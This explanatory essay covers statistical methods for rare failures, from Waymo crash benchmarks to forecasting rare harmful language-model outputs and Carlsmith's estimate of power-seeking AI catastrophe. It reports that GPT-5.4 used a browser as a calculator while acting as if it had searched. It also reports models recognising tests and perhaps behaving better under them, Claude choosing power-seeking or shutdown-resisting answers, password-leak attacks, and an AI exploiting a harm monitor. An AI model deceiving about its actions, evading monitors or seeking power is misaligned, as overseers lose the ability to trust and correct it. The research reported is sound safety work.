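There is much less evidence in a new city. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which its charts show as a 100% reduction. But the benchmark predicts only about 1.9 such crashes over 8.6 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as Atlanta's human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Three months earlier, the predicted number was 1.2 and that chance was 30%.

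Waymo also breaks its crashes down by type, a method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, introduced when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. These are some of the figures for injury crashes:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
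| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the crashes expected of human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's. In most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all US operators between 2021 and 2024, and found that the driverless car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. Jang cautions that this count would make the cars look better than they are if their abrupt braking caused other drivers to hit them.

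Some types remain unsettled. Head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed numbered 9, against 13 expected, and this difference is not statistically significant.

### Human drivers on the same streets

A county's average crash rate is a poor benchmark for a taxi service, which spends more of its time in busy districts. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, therefore worked out the rate that human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo does. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. With mₛ for Waymo's miles in cell s and hₛ for the human crash rate there, the benchmark is:

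B = (m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … ) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + … )

This adjustment is the same exposure-weighted average, applied to human crash rates with weights from Waymo's driving. It raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco, and from 4.31 to 4.91 in the Phoenix area. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 32% below the unadjusted San Francisco rate and 50% below the adjusted one.

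All of the study's authors worked for Waymo, and the adjustment usually helps the company, but not always. Waymo drove its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the adjustment lowered the human benchmark for those miles. In Los Angeles, it left the benchmark rate of serious-injury crashes almost unchanged.

Waymo's published benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues made this adjustment using commercial traffic data and Waymo's first 127 million miles. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., hours that make up a larger share of Waymo's driving than of human driving. Matching the human benchmark to Waymo's driving by both place and time made it 1.41 to 1.71 times the rate for all drivers.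 Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%), and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

Goodall estimated Autopilot's crash rate on the mix of roads that drivers in general use, while Chen and colleagues estimated the human crash rate on the mix of roads that Waymo uses. Chen and colleagues' calculation needs only human crash rates, which exist for nearly every street. To estimate how Waymo would do if it replaced all the driving in a county, an analyst would need its crash rate in places and conditions where it has hardly driven.

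### Crashes that nobody reports, and cars with nobody in them

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles does not by itself make a comparison valid, since the result still depends on how researchers build the benchmark. For example, federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report even minor crashes, while human drivers never report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to allow for this. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage there.

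The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, went through the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the roughly 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and 81% fewer injury crashes. Crash rates varied widely between cities, which the overall 68% doesn't show. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the Austin sample was small. The whole comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles.

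Unlike human-driven cars, robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag are down by 82%, the same as crashes that injure someone, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's lower injury rate.

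### Snow, freeways and new software

Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Its five areas also get hardly any snow, and Chen and colleagues note that the service stops in very heavy rain, fog or blowing sand. Waymo answers that the human benchmark comes from the same places and so contains no appreciable snow either. The comparison is therefore fair for those cities, but it gives no information about a snowy one, because a context with zero weight adds nothing to the average, however high its failure rate. If Waymo moved to a city where a tenth of its miles were in snow, and had 10 injury crashes per million miles in snow and its usual 0.67 elsewhere, its overall rate there would be 1.6 per million miles.

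Moving onto freeways could instead lower a robotaxi company's overall rate without any improvement in its cars. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US fatality rate per mile in 2023 was 2.7 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. Waymo has driven few freeway miles so far. It leaves them out of the comparison and plans to report them separately. It will need a local benchmark for each city, since human drivers have 3.5 times as many injury crashes per freeway mile in Atlanta as in Phoenix.

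Software updates raise a similar problem. Waymo's total combines miles driven by every version it has used since it began driverless service, and a new version may behave differently. The company replies that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data by version would weaken the statistics, and that it evaluates each new version before release by other methods, including simulation.

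This matters more for deaths than for serious injuries. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles in total by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. If a new version drove that far without a serious-injury crash, the 3 ÷ n rule would put its rate of such crashes below 0.06 per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.21. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take about sixteen months at 4 million a week, and Waymo may well have replaced the software by then.

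It is also unsafe to infer the death rate from the injury rate. Scanlon and McMurry's team found that fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions, so good performance in minor crashes may not carry over. Waymo cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it covers only the kinds of crash that human drivers have already had.

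### One bad context in a good average

An overall rate puts only a loose limit on the rate in any single context. Since no context can have a negative failure rate, the most that R allows is:

rᵢ ≤ R ÷ wᵢ

A context that makes up 1% of Waymo's miles could have at most 0.67 ÷ 0.01, or 67, injury crashes per million miles, which is nearly 18 times the human benchmark. A less extreme case would be just as hard to notice, because 20 injury crashes per million miles in that 1% and 0.47 everywhere else would still give an overall rate of 0.67.

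Waymo argues that at this scale its cars regularly meet difficult situations, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and that its crash rates would be higher if the cars handled them badly. This argument is convincing for situations that cause a large share of human crashes, but much weaker for situations that make up a very small share of driving.

The best protection is to publish the parts as well as the total, and Waymo releases its crashes and miles in enough detail for outsiders to regroup them. One per cent of its driving is 2.7 million miles. Average human drivers would have about ten injury crashes over that distance, so an analyst who separated out a context that made up 1% of the driving could tell whether Waymo's injury crash rate there was several times the human rate. Human drivers would have only about 0.6 serious-injury crashes over the same miles, too few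 for a useful comparison. The analyst would also have to think of the context and have a record of how many miles the cars had driven in it.

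## Rare harmful outputs across millions of language model queries

A company that runs a large language model can't list every context its model will face, the way a robotaxi company can list the streets its cars use. Each query is in effect its own context, and users keep sending queries that nobody has sent before. Some queries are far more dangerous than others, and the company can test only a tiny fraction of them.

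Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10 million queries and receives 10 million queries a day. We should expect one harmful answer a day on average. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer on any day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, where n is 10 million, or about 63%. Over a week, it is about 99.9%. Both figures would be lower if harmful answers came in bursts, for example because many people copied a dangerous prompt on the same day.

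A test of 3,000 queries has only a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful answer, so it would almost certainly miss the problem. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a test that finds no harmful answers shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow 10,000 harmful answers a day. To support a claim of 1 in 10 million, testers would need to check the answers to 30 million queries and find none harmful.

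### Which query, and which answer

Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Let p(x) be the probability that query x gets a harmful answer. The overall rate of harmful answers is the average of p(x) over all queries, weighted by how often users send each one.

A rate of 1 harmful output in 10 million queries could mean that every query carries the same small risk, or that one query in 10 million always gets a harmful answer. The second case is worse in one respect, because anyone who finds that query can reuse it. Researchers have developed several methods for measuring rare outputs, which average over different things.

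### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, developed a way to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing goes wrong. They call p(x), the probability that query x produces a harmful output, the query's elicitation probability. A query that got a safe answer in the test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, and knowing which helps testers forecast failures. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. If the harmful output is one exact answer, they can calculate its probability from those the model assigns to each successive word.

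Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once.

The formula for the probability of at least one failure among independent contexts gives the aggregate risk from the elicitation probabilities. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because the model samples each answer separately once the queries are fixed. But nobody knows the elicitation probabilities of queries that users have not yet sent.

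To estimate the highest ones, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, which rises as p rises:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they assume a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so:

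ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast of the worst-query risk. Extreme value theory allows three general shapes for such a tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The straight line implies that it will shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

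| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the model answered each test query once, it would have about a 0.1% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst query would have about a 1.7% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries, would be about 12%. The aggregate risk is higher because thousands of less dangerous queries add to it. Jones and colleagues likewise found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to get a harmful answer.

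### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries for each question. For four models, the researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The Gumbel forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors hardly matter, and the average error in the probability was below two percentage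 points. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Forecasts of the other two quantities were better. When no test query exceeded the threshold, forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with a factor of thousands for the bell curve. For aggregate risk over deployments of up to 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the bell curve.

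These experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each query and searched them for the keyword. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, though the simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the deployment, the forecast correctly predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.

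Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, meaning choices that go against what the developers want. The contexts were 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that tell a model, for example, to act as a medical assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

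The deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a day with 10 million queries is a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would require millions or billions of test queries. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

### Measuring one query at a time

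The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and plain sampling is a slow way to measure a very small one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If P(o) is the probability of answer o under the real model and Q(o) its probability under the altered one, then:

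p(x) ≈ average of h(o) × P(o) ÷ Q(o)

The average runs over answers from the altered model, and h(o) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the altered one gives the same answer 1 time in 10. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is then 100 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate. A thousand samples from the real model would usually contain no harmful answers.

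Angell and colleagues found that this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. To have something to compare it with, they also took 10,000 ordinary samples for each of 313 harmful requests. This table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
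| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The model built the single answer by always choosing the most probable next word. A tester who looked only at that answer would have rated the last four models almost equally safe.

Each of these probabilities applies to one exact wording, and a small change in wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the riskiest paraphrase raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise measurement for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the same request differently.

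To move from single queries to a deployment, they let F(τ) be the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. If the deployment draws its n queries independently, then:

P(at least one query above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Estimates of F from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the results for the other 70% well. But Angell and colleagues split the paraphrases at random, and nearly every original request had versions in both groups. So the experiment is good evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but hardly any evidence about new kinds of request.

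### Averages over chosen sets of prompts

Importance sampling can also concentrate on the inputs that a model tends to get wrong. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to benchmarks on which models make very few errors. Its estimates of error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% had standard errors of about 1% of the estimate. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

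Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reached rare events through the chain rule. They generated artificial prompts of about 40 word fragments from a small model's vocabulary, and measured how often a model's answer ran on to an extreme length. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its medium reasoning setting, gave answers of at least 492 tokens (words or parts of words) to the top tenth of prompts. They then generated more prompts like those, took the top tenth again, and repeated the process:

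P(at least 6,000 tokens) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴

The second and third steps had thresholds of 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the prompts in the last group produced answers of at least 6,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 prompts in total. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one answer that long, too few for a useful estimate.

The result depends heavily on the artificial prompts. When Eshra and colleagues built them from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by a factor of nearly 100. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to normal use. Eshra and colleagues say the figures provide a common measure for comparing models and do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

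In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models the same 90 or so safety prompts up to 100 times each, without any special sampling, and averaged the failure rates. Multiplying the average by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. For 100,000 queries, that is 5,361 harmful answers from Google's Gemma 3N and 1,262 from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a ratio of about 4. The ratio rises to 11 if failures to refuse also count, and falls to 2.5 if gibberish counts too.

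Those totals apply only to a service whose users send only prompts like the 90 in the test. If one query in 10,000 is like these and the rest are harmless, Gemma's total of 5,361 falls to about 0.5. Repeating the test prompts more times would make the estimated rate for each one more precise, but would add no information about other prompts. Broadwater also warns that failures may be correlated, for example because of a fault in the service that runs the model, which would make the estimates less certain than they look.

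| Work | What it estimates | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk | Machine-written queries on one subject, or system prompts |
| Angell and colleagues | Probability of harm for one query | The model's possible answers to that query |
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Average error rate | Benchmark inputs |
| Eshra and colleagues | Share of prompts that produce an extreme answer | Artificial prompts |
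| Broadwater | Average failure rate per answer | Repeated answers to about 90 prompts |

### Whether future queries resemble past ones

None of these five takes an average over a company's real traffic. OpenAI tried to do so in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model and replaced the last answer in each with one written by the new model. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, forecast how often each kind would occur after release, and later compared the forecasts with the actual rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

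Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Changes in what users asked caused little of that error. When Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, most of the large errors remained, because the simulation did not fully reproduce the tools and software around the model. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Old queries were therefore good substitutes for new ones, at least for behaviour this common and for models released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold if a new model can do things its predecessors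 could not.

Overall, the simulation's forecasts did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

Simulation also cannot measure failure rates as low as those at the start of this section. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Developers have to extrapolate to estimate the rates of rarer failures, and the rarest queries are the hardest to check for whether the future will resemble the past.

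Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Gumbel forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

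They trace such errors to three causes. The top ten scores vary by chance from one test to the next, which tends to make the forecast too high. The true tail may also curve rather than follow a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, deployment may include a rare and dangerous kind of query that is missing from the test. The line then describes only the other queries, and the forecast is too low.

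A test can miss dangerous queries even when it looks almost identical to deployment. Suppose a company expects a million queries, and 2 in a million belong to a new and very dangerous kind. The deployment has an 86% chance of including at least one of them, while a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.2% chance. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two standard measures of the difference between distributions can be as small as you like while the gap between the worst queries is as large as you like. Showing that this month's traffic looks like last month's therefore provides very little evidence about rare, dangerous queries.

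A developer can account for dangerous queries becoming more common in deployment if it knows a limit on the increase. If queries above each high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can forecast the risk for ten times as many queries. In the invented example, this would raise the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. But a developer would struggle to justify any such limit for a kind of query that the test never included. Attackers make this harder because they change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

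A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional safety and ability tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated deployments as tests at close to the same rate as real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured elicitation probabilities will be too low, which will bias forecasts extrapolated from them downwards.

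### Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, used the test to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In their main experiment, a small language model had instructions never to reveal a password. The most effective attacks were so rare that a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

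Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about sixtyfold, and so the error itself roughly eightfold. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error less than sixfold, although it lowered the highest probability of a leak by about as much. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts.

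A model whose failures are easy to forecast can still be unsafe. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the rule that stopped training from making answers riskier, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Because the score covered only the first word of an answer, a model could also learn to leak the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained one in none.

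The method still depends on the developer knowing what kinds of query to expect. When the test contained only the mildest attacks and the deployment contained the stronger ones, the squared error before training rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training corrected most of this error, but only because it used samples of those stronger attacks.

### A limit on the risk of each action

The methods so far produce estimates before release. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) aim to calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm from each action when an AI system proposes it. A guardrail would block the action if the limit were too high.

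Their approach keeps a list of theories about how the world works, each with a probability that changes as evidence comes in. Suppose that there are three theories, which started out equally likely:

| Theory | Current probability | Probability that the proposed action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.1% |
| B | 18% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is 2.2%, but if theory C is true, it is 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Their upper limit on the probability of harm is the highest probability under any theory they keep. They prove that if α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, the limit holds with probability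 at least 1 − δ for every action in every context, however long the system runs.

With α at 0.1, the guardrail drops theory C and the limit is 5%, but the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 70%. To raise that probability to 95%, α has to be below 0.017. Theory C then stays on the list, and the limit rises to 60%. More evidence against theory C would eventually remove it from the list.

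Small limits still add up over a deployment. Bengio and colleagues give the example of 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing harm, which together have a 93% chance of causing it at least once. More generally, if the guardrail allows only actions with a limit of at most c, the union bound gives:

P(any harm in n actions) ≤ δ + n × c

δ is counted only once, because a single guarantee covers all the contexts, but c is counted for every action. If δ is 0.5%, c would have to be at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the chance of any harm in 10 million answers to at most 1%. A company could do better by adding up the actual limits for each request and stopping when the total reached its budget, because a request for a recipe should have a far lower limit than a question about poisons.

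Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. Each game lasted at most 25 turns. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed frequent explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of causing one. With a small α, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded and the player won little. It usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion when α was large.

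The guarantee's main advantage over the forecasts is that it holds even if future queries do not resemble past ones. But the true theory must be on the list from the start, with a probability above zero. Omitting that theory is as serious as omitting a failure from a fault tree. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to calculate the probabilities for a realistic system. A neural network could estimate them, but the AI system that proposes the actions might then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

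## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of catastrophe from AI

Forecasts of rare outputs start from samples of a model's answers, but there are no samples of humanity permanently losing control to AI systems. That has never happened and could happen only once, so estimates of its probability rest on judgement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, broke that judgement into six steps. He wanted to estimate the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power that nobody meant them to have and cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

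### The six premises

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
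| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He gave the second premise a 20% chance of failing, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning strategically. On the third, he expected fully safe systems to be very hard to build, but also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous ones before release. On the fourth, he thought smaller accidents would serve as warnings, but doubted that every developer would heed them. He gave the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far less severe than the disempowerment of humanity.

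Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the first five numbers, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, are enough to double the product.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to all such estimates because they lack a reference class, a set of similar past events to count. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. This is a serious difference from the reactor study, which could at least use counts of failed pumps. Splitting the question into six does not supply the missing data, but it does show where two people disagree.

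The chain rule allows the percentages to be multiplied only because each is conditional on the earlier premises holding. If premise 4 can come true only when the first three do, its unconditional probability is 13.5%, not 65%. An assessor who put 13.5% in the fourth row would count the first three premises twice and get a total of about 1.1%.

The conditional form also makes the estimate easy to update. Anyone who thinks the first two premises have already come true can drop them, which leaves 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%. But this works only if the remaining probabilities were estimated assuming the earlier premises were true, and critics of the method doubt that people can make estimates this way.

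### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

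By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

That March, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to warn against this style of reasoning. A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen, by listing enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities.

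One surprise can't refute a forecast of 2%, since such events should happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 75% after four stages is better evidence of an error, because it concerns what Silver should have believed once he had seen Trump succeed. But some of his error had little to do with multiplication. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver said the figures were "subjective odds" not based on a statistical model. He thought there was too little history to build one, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972.

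Silver later suggested that a starting estimate of 10% to 12% would have been reasonable. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, was unimpressed and suspected Silver would not have revised the number if Trump had lost. Wang had simply followed the polls, which had long pointed to Trump.

### Why multiplied stages can come out too low

Yudkowsky's complaint covers three different mistakes, and a forecaster can make any of them without the others.

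One mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to survive Silver's "endgame" stage. Multiplying the probabilities of the six stages gives the probability of winning by that route, which is at most the probability of winning. Carlsmith accepts that his own total is a lower bound for the same reason. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and says he would worry much less if he learned one of his premises was false.

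Forecasters can also fail to condition on the earlier stages. Suppose Silver had considered two theories equally likely. If Trump was a passing fad, he had a 10% chance at each stage, and if he was a strong candidate, he had a 90% chance. Viewed from August, each stage would then have had a 50% chance, as Silver said. But the probability of passing all six would have been the average of 0.1⁶ and 0.9⁶, or 27%, which is seventeen times the product of the six 50% figures. After four successes, the fad theory would have been almost ruled out, and the chance of passing the last two stages would have been 81%.

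Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule get this wrong, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes our beliefs much less than watching him win them.

The remaining mistake is avoiding extreme probabilities. For the last two stages to have a combined chance of about 75%, one might need a probability of 90% and the other a little over 80%. Without a market to support them, those numbers would have sounded overconfident. The effect grows with the number of steps. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step can't give an event that requires twenty steps more than about a 12% chance. For the event to have a 90% chance, the steps would have to average about 99.5% each.

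Carlsmith tried to check for this by merging his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He considered the check weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule holds for any number of stages. These mistakes are all in the numbers people put in or in how they interpret the answer.

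Yudkowsky's "egregious" example of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman that estimated the chance of success for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology will revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had looked for other routes to success and found none that mattered. For example, he put the chance of physical revival, as opposed to a computer simulation of the brain, at under 0.1%. He conceded that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that their combined probability was 75%, but said he had since corrected this. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine a series of surprises and take in what they would mean.

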